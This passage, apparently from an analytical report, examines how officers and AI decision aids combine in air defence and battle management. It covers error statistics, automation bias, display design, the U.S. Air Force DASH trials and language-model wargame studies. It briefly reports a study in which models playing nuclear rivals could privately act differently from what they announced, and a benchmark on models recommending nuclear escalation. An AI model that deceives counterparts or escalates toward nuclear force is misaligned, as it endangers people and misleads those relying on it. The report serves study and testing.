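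The formula is unreliable when one partner is much weaker than the other. If the machine's sensitivity is less than 0.3 times the person's, the formula predicts that the pair will perform worse than the person alone. But the pair could do at least as well as the person alone if the person ignored the machine.

Combining a person and a machine helps most when they are about equally good. In the detailed calculations, a person with a sensitivity of 1 gains only 0.08 from a machine with a sensitivity of 0.5, and adds only 0.06 to a machine with a sensitivity of 2. These small gains disappear easily. A person who trusts the weaker machine too much does worse than he would alone, and one who overrides the stronger machine too often makes the pair do worse than the machine alone.

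Suppose the machine is right in 90 per cent of cases and the officer in 80 per cent, independently of each other. In 100 cases, they disagree in 26 on average, and the machine is right in 18 of those. If the officer settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is right 85 per cent of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. If he overrides the machine only when he has a good reason, and does so six times, correctly in four cases and wrongly in two, the pair is right 92 per cent of the time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) concludes that a person who cannot tell when he or the machine is likely to be wrong should either always follow the machine's advice or always ignore it.

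Campagner and colleagues turn this into a test that a team can run on its records. If the pair keeps every answer on which person and machine agree, it is more accurate than either partner alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when overriding the machine, and the machine is right more often than wrong when the person defers to it. They applied the test to seven clinical studies, some of which used simulated AI advice, and found that the pair was more accurate than either partner in three.

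In the study of knee scans, the radiologists alone were right 76 per cent of the time, the AI 80 per cent and the pair 77 per cent. When the radiologists kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right in 202 of 440 cases (46 per cent). In a study of bowel lesions, the doctors alone were right 77 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 80 per cent. When those doctors kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right in 954 of 1,205 cases (79 per cent). A military team would need its own records, because doctors reading scans have no enemy trying to deceive them, but it could easily count such cases after any exercise.

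### Failures with a shared cause

The calculations so far assume that the person and the machine err independently. Meyer and Kuchar warn that their figures are probably too high because an operator and an aid often receive correlated information. An officer who checks a classifier's answer by looking at the same blurred photograph is unlikely to catch an error that the blur caused.

Nuclear engineers have studied the problem longest. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. A plant with two pumps should survive the loss of one, but if the same technician fitted the wrong seal in both, they can fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on such failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975. The handbook *Procedures for Treating Common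 Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) describes the analytical techniques in detail.

The simplest technique is the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines beta as the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, such as miscalibration or improper maintenance. If each of two checks fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is approximately

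$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

The term βq covers failures from the common cause, which the model assumes always disables both checks. The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* leaves these coincidences out, which makes little difference when failures are rare.

In an illustrative case, two checks each fail 5 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of cases. If a fifth of the failures have a common source, that source makes both checks fail in 1 per cent of cases, and each has a further 4 per cent chance of failing independently. Both then fail in 0.01 + 0.04², or 1.16 per cent, of cases, more than four times as often.

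| Share of failures with a common cause (illustrative) | Two checks both fail | Three checks all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| A fifth | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| Half | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Adding a third check of the same kind reduces the 1.16 per cent only to 1.01 per cent, while keeping two checks and halving the share of common failures reduces it to 0.70 per cent. A headquarters that already has two officers looking at the same display would therefore gain more from moving one of them to a different sensor than from adding a third officer.

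A person and a machine rarely fail equally often, so a formula that allows for different rates may suit them better. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the probability that both are wrong as

$$e_h e_m + \rho\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)\,e_m(1-e_m)}$$

where e_h and e_m are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both rates are 5 per cent, the beta-factor result of 1.16 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. Now return to the machine that misses 5 per cent of hostile aircraft and the officer who misses 10. When either alarm was enough, the system missed 0.5 per cent of them. With a correlation of 0.2, it misses 1.8 per cent.

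Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on the correlation, above which no method of combining answers by confidence can help. Their simple formula for this limit is exact only for detectors that do little better than guessing, so it should not be the basis for deciding whether to add a check to an accurate system.

Shared causes of error also affect false alarms. Suppose a fifth of the machine's false flags are airliners with failed transponders, and the officer, who relies on the same transponder signal, accepts all of these but 10 per cent of the other false flags. In peacetime he would pass about 56 harmless aircraft instead of 20, and the share of accepted flags that are correct would fall from 30 to 13 per cent. Giving him the airline's flight plan would reduce these errors more than telling him to be careful.

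Beta is harder to estimate than to use. Nuclear plants have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, but few forces have comparable records of officers and classifiers failing together. A large enough trial can provide an estimate. In 1,000 cases, the illustrative checks would fail together about 12 times if a fifth of failures had a common cause and 2 or 3 times if none did. In 100 cases, the expected numbers are 1.2 and 0.25, so a trial of that size could easily produce no joint failures either way.

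### Deadlines, queues and an enemy who adapts

These calculations treat each case as if it arrived alone and could wait. In the peacetime example, the machine produces about 26 flags an hour, and at two minutes each the officer is busy for 52 minutes of every hour. Flags queue because they arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. Under a standard queueing formula for these conditions, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the officer is busy. With u at 0.87, a flag waits nearly 14 minutes on average before he starts on it. If he has three minutes to identify an aircraft, about seven flags in ten will miss the deadline before he looks at them. Setting the machine to detect 90 per cent of hostile aircraft would cut the average wait to just over a minute.

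*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and defend software, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and monitoring queue length. If a competent reviewer cannot finish in time, it recommends letting the machine act within limits people have set in advance, instead of pretending that someone reviews each action. That is reasonable for reversible actions, but a weapon may need to hold fire instead.

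An enemy can also change the rates. A detection rate of 95 per cent may be an average of 99 per cent for nine-tenths of approaches and 59 per cent for the rest, perhaps those at very low altitude. An enemy who discovers this will send every aircraft in low. The enemy can also deceive either the person or the machine, which can get a bomber through if both must agree before the battery fires, or make the battery waste missiles or fire at an airliner if either alarm is enough.

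The division into hostile and harmless may be too simple. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock point out that American rules defined a conflict between two aircraft as coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They add that a controller may act at 8 miles when many aircraft are climbing and descending, but be unconcerned at 6 miles in level flight. A foreign reconnaissance plane or a defecting pilot is also hard to classify as either hostile or harmless, and two officers who disagree may both have good reasons.

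The base rate is often the least certain number, because a force may have gone years without an attack. In the peacetime example, 30 per cent of the flags that passed both checks were right. This would fall to 4 per cent if only one of the 10,000 aircraft were hostile, and rise to 81 per cent if 100 were. An officer who needs to be 95 per cent sure should hold fire in all three cases. The flags would be reliable enough to fire on only if at least about 4.3 per cent of the aircraft were hostile, and a commander may be able to judge whether the share is above or below that figure without knowing it exactly.

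## How to present the machine's answer, and how people use it

Most of the calculations so far give the machine's answer a fixed or ideal weight in the officer's decision. The weight a real officer gives it depends partly on how it appears on his screen. The table shows the six main forms a designer can choose from, using the same unidentified aircraft approaching the airfield as the example for each.

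| Form | What the officer sees | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised data | Course, height, speed, transponder replies and flight plans side by side | He reaches his own judgement and may notice something the program ignores | Slow when there are many tracks |
| Assessment with uncertainty | "Probably hostile, 70 per cent" | Shows him which tracks deserve his time | The figure may be wrong, or he may ignore it |
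| Ranked options | "1. Send a fighter. 2. Call by radio. 3. Prepare to fire." | Reminds him of alternatives | The best option may be missing from the list |
| Single recommendation | "Send a fighter" | Quick to read | He may accept it without looking further |
| Request for approval | "Send fighter 2? Yes or no" | Nothing happens if he is busy | Pressing "yes" can become a habit |
| Action open to veto | "Fighter 2 leaves in 20 seconds. Stop?" | Works when he is overloaded | Nobody may have agreed to the action |

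A display can combine several forms, for example by putting a recommendation next to the flight data that support it.

People can misuse a machine's answer in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, which means relying on the machine's advice, or on the lack of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. It can lead an officer to accept a wrong "hostile" label or to miss a bomber because no alarm sounded. The other is disuse, which researchers often call algorithm aversion when someone rejects good advice in favour of his own judgement.

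### Cadets, civilians and an aircraft to identify

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both mistakes among 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

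In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

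Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The civilians therefore had good reason to believe a well-tested adviser. The difference between the groups remained after the analysis controlled for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. However, background in AI did not predict errors in that analysis, so learning about AI may not be why the cadets made fewer of them.

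The evidence on disuse is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, and the percentages are based on 516. These therefore seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who answered "hostile", received the advice "hostile" and kept his answer would be counted as rejecting it.

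The advice was also a single word, "friendly" or "hostile". Officers may respond differently to a language model that gives fluent reasons and answers their objections.

The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The experiment measured each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot judge it better.

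The curve shows how often people changed their minds, which was a mistake only when the advice was wrong. Its top end is based on only 25 of the 9,000 people, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly. Nobody assigned people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. Still, a headquarters that gives its staff a one-hour introduction to AI should check afterwards whether they accept more wrong advice than before.

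### Information or a recommendation

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, gave people an imperfect aid for identifying aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. The aid supplied either status information about the aircraft or a recommended identification. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered more among people who received recommendations. People given status information still have to draw their own conclusion, which gives them a chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

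In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants match targets with units that could fire on them. An automated aid either organised the information or recommended a decision in one of three ways, and it was right 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Participants decided faster with correct advice than by hand. When the 80 per cent aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with all three kinds of recommendation than with organised information. When the 60 per cent aid was wrong, performance suffered with organised information as well. Rovira and her colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

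Eighteen people is a small sample, but professionals also perform worse when an aid fails. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. When the aid was imperfect, their performance on this main task fell significantly. They also felt more confident about working without the aid, which could easily lead them to stop using it, even after it has improved.

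These experiments favour showing information, provided that people have time to use it. Suppose an officer needs 45 seconds per track with organised data and makes 2 errors in 100 tracks, but needs only 20 seconds with a recommendation and makes 4. At 60 tracks an hour, the officer has time for either, so the data display is better. At 120 tracks an hour, using the recommendations would take 40 minutes, but using the data display would take 90, so the officer would not get to a third of the tracks.

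In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) looked for the point at which operators become overloaded. They had 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirect missiles in flight to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance is likely to suffer once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

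In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. The overloaded officers who most need a recommendation are therefore also the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Designers could give each officer fewer tracks, or show the two or three facts behind each recommendation next to it so that the officer can check it quickly.

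### How far aided people fall short

Disuse is harder to notice than automation bias because it rarely causes a spectacular accident. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured disuse by comparing people's performance with the best they could have achieved. Participants judged whether random-dot images contained more orange or more blue. An aid with a sensitivity of 3 gave its answer first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer was correct.

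In the first of three experiments, 40 participants made about 16 errors per 100 images alone and about 10 with the aid. They would have made 7 if they had always copied the aid, so they overrode it too often to get its full benefit. The aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, and Bartlett and McCarley's figures imply that ideal use of this information would have reduced the errors to about 3.

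It is unclear how people combined their own answers with the aid's. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with several simple strategies, including tossing a coin whenever the person and the aid disagreed, and siding with the aid in 93 per cent of disagreements. People's sensitivity fell between the levels these two strategies predicted, closer to the second. But the way their thresholds shifted after each answer from the aid did not fit the second strategy well. In a third experiment, which awarded points for correct answers, people still fell well short of using the aid ideally.

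*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people combined their judgements with a machine's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) reviews experiments in which users began with a high opinion of an aid but lost trust after seeing it fail, even when it still performed better than they did. It also describes an experiment in which an aid was right 80 per cent of the time, and people who usually agreed with it did better than those who agreed less often.

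A campaign against automation bias can do harm if it teaches officers to override a good machine. The number of machine errors that officers catch can also be a misleading measure of performance. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose one machine errs in 1 case out of 100 and its officer catches 20% of its errors, while another errs in 10 out of 100 and its officer catches 70%. The first officer and machine together let through 0.8 errors per 100 cases, and the second pair lets through 3. The first officer is less vigilant, but his headquarters makes fewer mistakes, unless an enemy learns how to cause the errors he misses.

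### When a pair beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average aided person did better than about 74 per cent of unaided people. But the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

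The result depended strongly on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
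| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The knee-scan and bowel studies described earlier fit this pattern. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as is usual in a headquarters.

The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of answers, as in identifying an aircraft, the human-machine pair did worse on average than its better member alone (−0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better on average (0.19), but this figure rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. A staff may benefit more from a machine that drafts parts of a plan than from one that recommends a yes or no, but none of this evidence comes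 from staffs planning real operations.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In a follow-up limited to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results because few studies had tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The main pattern matches the earlier analysis, even though the two shared almost no studies.

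Leaving law and ethics aside, *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should take part at all when people could do better by always following the AI. A commander cannot ignore law and ethics, and he also has a practical reason to keep a person involved, since the machine's advantage was measured in tests and may disappear when an enemy tries to deceive it. But the person's review may not make routine decisions more accurate. If the machine is better at those, the person can contribute more by handling cases where its confidence is low or by checking evidence it does not receive.

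Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to rule out a loss. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results than the others, though they may also have differed in other ways.

### Which remedies work

Of the common remedies, displaying the machine's confidence takes the least time to use, since a number can be read in a second or so. The evidence that it helps is mixed. In Bartlett and McCarley's second experiment, the aid gave its answer without the strength of its evidence, and people gained just as much from it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of confidence displays in 2024, and Wickens and Colcombe had earlier found none for graded alerts in the cockpit. Other experiments did find gains. In a driving simulation that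 Swanson describes, people drove better with alarms that grew louder with the danger than with alarms of a single loudness, partly because the single alarm startled them into reacting too fast.

A designer can also let the machine answer "uncertain". An aid with a sensitivity of 2 is right 84 per cent of the time if it must always answer. Under the bell-curve model, it is right 96 per cent of the time if it answers only in the clearer half of cases. In Swanson's test of such aids in a visual search task, they tended to help more than an aid that always answered, but the difference was not conclusive. The approach still gives the officer a definite list of cases that need his attention, unlike a percentage on every track.

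Explanations add reading time, about 25 seconds per 100 words, and can increase trust in a bad machine as well as a good one. Swanson reports that when users learned why an aid might make mistakes, they relied on a less reliable aid as much as on a more reliable one. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people's gain over working alone was larger when the AI explained its answers.

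*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, may help to resolve this. When people received explanations and also learned whether their decisions were right, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. With explanations but no such feedback, they tended to do worse than the better one alone. This makes sense, because people can learn which explanations to believe only by finding out which were wrong. But researchers still need to confirm the effect by varying the feedback deliberately, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants fell short despite feedback after every image. In the field, officers may learn the truth about a target weeks later or never, so they would have to get most of this practice in exercises.

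Another remedy is to have the officer record his own judgement before he sees the machine's, as suggested earlier for every tenth track at the airfield. It is uncertain whether this reduces over-reliance. The cadets always answered first, so we cannot tell from that experiment what difference the order made. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier work in which people depended on an aid about as much whether its advice came before or after the image.

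In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with healthier ones, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with simply showing them explanations. But the designs that reduced over-reliance the most were also the least popular, and a crew that dislikes a procedure may find a way around it.

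Answering first and waiting also take time, which can be a serious problem when cases queue. The officer in the earlier peacetime example receives about 26 flags an hour and spends two minutes on each. If the screen made him wait an extra ten seconds per flag, the average time before he got to a flag would rise from nearly 14 minutes to about 37. If answering first added 30 seconds per flag, he would have 65 minutes of work every hour and would never catch up. Answering first on only every tenth flag would add an average of three seconds per flag, but it might do little to make him more careful with the other nine.

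Deliberately inserted errors are meant to stop an officer from assuming that the machine is always right. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, summarised by Swanson, users of a perfect aid relied on it without looking at any other information, while users of an imperfect aid were less complacent. The people who caught the imperfect aid's errors were the ones who looked at other information. This supports letting officers see the machine fail during training, but it does not show that planting errors in a live system works. The air traffic controllers' reaction suggests that too many failures could lead people to stop using the system.

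If a headquarters planted one wrong label in every 50 flags, the officer would see about four per shift and spend eight minutes on them. The software would have to remove each one before it could reach a weapon, and notify him afterwards that it was a test. Training exercises can provide the same experience without that danger.

### Matching the form to the time and the machine

The choice depends on how accurately the machine and the officer each do the same task in the time available. Swanson cites a finding that aids less than about 70 per cent reliable leave people worse off than no aid. But a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time may help a tired operator who is right 60 per cent of the time and hinder an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time. Where targets are rare, designers should also measure what share of the machine's alarms are true.

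| Time for the decision | Machine less accurate than the officer | About equally accurate | Machine clearly more accurate, including against deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Organised data only | Single recommendation with one or two supporting facts | Action within limits the commander has set, with a veto if anyone has time to use it |
| Minutes | Organised data; the machine's view on request | Assessment with uncertainty, next to the evidence behind it | Single recommendation with its reasons; the officer overrides it when he has evidence the machine lacks |
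| Hours | Organised data, with the machine's drafts as a source of ideas | Ranked options, shown after the staff have sketched their own | Ranked options, with separate checks of the facts and the law |

Accuracy alone does not justify moving to a form that gives the machine more authority. Firing at a crewed aircraft cannot be undone, so the airfield battery should keep requesting approval even if the machine proves more accurate than the officer.

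The table also suggests changing how the battery identifies aircraft, a task the officer has three minutes to complete. If trials show that he and the expert system are about equally accurate, his screen should display an assessment with its uncertainty and the rules behind it, instead of a single recommended identity.

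## Testing the combination before it is used

To settle which display suits the battery, testers have to measure the officer alone, the machine alone, and the officer using the machine. In the earlier coin-tossing example, the officer alone was right 80 per cent of the time, the machine 90 per cent and the pair 85 per cent. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern on average. If testers left out the machine alone, they would report a gain of five points and miss that the pair did worse than the machine. They also have to test the pair, because that is the arrangement the battery will use.

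*Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), a non-military study, compared human experts, AI alone and two ways of combining them, partly by counting casualties. It reports that its preferred combination made better decisions than the experts and took only slightly longer than the AI alone. The combination's developers ran the test themselves, so someone else would need to repeat the result.

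An officer who sees the same case twice may remember it, so testers can split the cases into two sets and the officers into two groups. One group handles set A unaided and set B with the machine, and the other does the reverse. Half of each group starts with the machine.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the design of the test. An ordinary week of traffic near the airfield would be almost entirely airliners with working transponders, so testers need to add rare cases, such as a bomber, degraded ones, such as a jammed radar, and deceptive ones, such as a bomber transmitting an airliner's code. They should also report results for each group separately, because an overall average can hide a weakness like the one against low-flying aircraft described earlier.

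### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has run the best-known recent trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event, software teams build tools for one step of battle management, and air battle managers try them in a simulated fight.

In the first Air Force DASH sprint, in spring 2025, software tools worked out which actions against an object were possible, permissible and desirable. An official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that crews worked first without the tools and then with them, on similar but not identical scenarios. With the tools, their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the crews worked without the tools first, and some from the later scenarios being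 easier.

DASH 2, in July 2025, covered choosing a weapon for each target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

Officials gave different figures for the software's speed. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. That makes the software 120 times faster per batch and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a factor of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH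 wargame*. These figures all measure how fast the software produces recommendations. If an officer then spent a minute checking each of the ten plans, the process would take just over ten minutes instead of 16.

The plans needed checking because some would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. To catch that error, an officer has to know both the weapon's sensor and the forecast. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund estimated that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

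The 6,000 solutions come to about 300 per problem. At 20 problems an hour, an officer has three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per solution. The software ranked its solutions, and an officer has little time to read far down each list, so testers should score the first few rather than the whole list.

In autumn 2025, DASH 3 moved on to complete courses of action, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

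The published accounts omit much of what a reader needs to interpret this gap, including who the judges were and whether they knew which plans came from software. The experimenters who tested CADET, the Army planning program described earlier, took more care. They put human and machine plans into the same spreadsheet style and assigned them to judges at random, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016).

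The accounts also do not give the number of plans. If the best tool produced 34 plans and one failed, its score would be 97 per cent, but its true success rate could plausibly be from 85 to almost 100 per cent. With 1,000 plans, the range would be about 96 to 98 per cent. The Air Force does not appear to have published a technical report that would settle such questions.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce valid plans 70 per cent of the time, and testers score 20 plans from each. The top score will average about 83 per cent through luck alone. Such luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 48 and 97 per cent, but it is a good reason to retest the winner on new cases. Comparing the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, would also be fairer.

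Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The 97 per cent therefore reflects both the software and its developers' preparation, which somebody would have to repeat in the field whenever the data changed. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

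The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The results therefore cannot show that developers have fixed the kind of error Claude described, in which software fails to account for clouds.

The accounts also give no accuracy score for the crew and software working together. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a starting point to build from. In service, the plan that matters would be the crew's finished plan, which could be better or worse than 97 per cent.

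The Air Force went on to chain several tools together in a May 2026 experiment called MASH, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The tools identified objects, matched weapons to them and generated courses of action. Testing tools together is useful because errors accumulate along a chain. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and any error spoils the plan, only 91 per cent of plans will be sound. The Air Force's model for developing an executable plan has 13 steps, including generating courses of action. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time, 67 per cent of plans would be sound.

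Ohlund said that early trends from MASH again showed much faster decisions, but that analysis was continuing. One captain estimated that his team could do five or six taskings with the tool in the time one used to take. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which software measured, in real time, runs with and without the companies' tools. It gives no accuracy figures.

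### Language models in wargames

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict. Researchers have used language models as players to see what the models would do or recommend in a crisis. This tests only the models, since no officer decides whether to follow their recommendations.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human players in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models differed systematically from people and from one another. How aggressive the models were also depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion between the players or just state the team's actions. A staff officer would probably not expect this choice of format to matter.

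*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Lamparth, 2024) found that five language models gave answers that differed in meaning. For most of them, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could affect the answer more than random word selection did.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They started with 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations and turned them into 9,514 questions by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They asked each of eight models every question five times.

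In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate. Their questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures a model's tendencies and consistency, but not whether its advice is good.

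The models were not very consistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. The researchers shuffled the options each time and left random word selection on, so either could have caused a change. A buyer at a demonstration where each question was asked only once would not see that another run might produce a different answer.

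In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, reacting to each other over many turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the violence.

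Deadlines changed the results. Payne's win rates imply that, against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline and two of six with one. There were few games, and the scenarios differed in other ways, but testing only without deadlines would have produced a different winner from testing only with them.

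These rates apply only to the models tested, but repeated runs, shuffled options, different countries and wordings, and scenarios with and without a deadline remain useful methods for testing newer ones. These methods don't measure the effect on officers, so a command staff would also need to give officers the advice and measure how their decisions change.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a machine has made no mistakes in 300 trials. If it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n trials is

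$$(1-p)^n$$

If a machine fails in 1 per cent of trials, its chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. A machine that fails more often has a smaller chance. After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate after any run without failures is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

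A single failure makes the claim considerably more expensive to support.

| Failures seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | About 6,300 |

An error rate of one per cent on harmless aircraft may be far too high when nearly all the traffic is harmless. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, testers would need the combination to classify about 30,000 harmless aircraft without a mistake.

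Each kind of error also needs its own trials. To show that the machine misses fewer than 1 per cent of hostile aircraft, testers need to try it on about 300 of them. If one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, they would have to watch about 300,000 aircraft to see that many, so in practice they have to stage or simulate the attacks.

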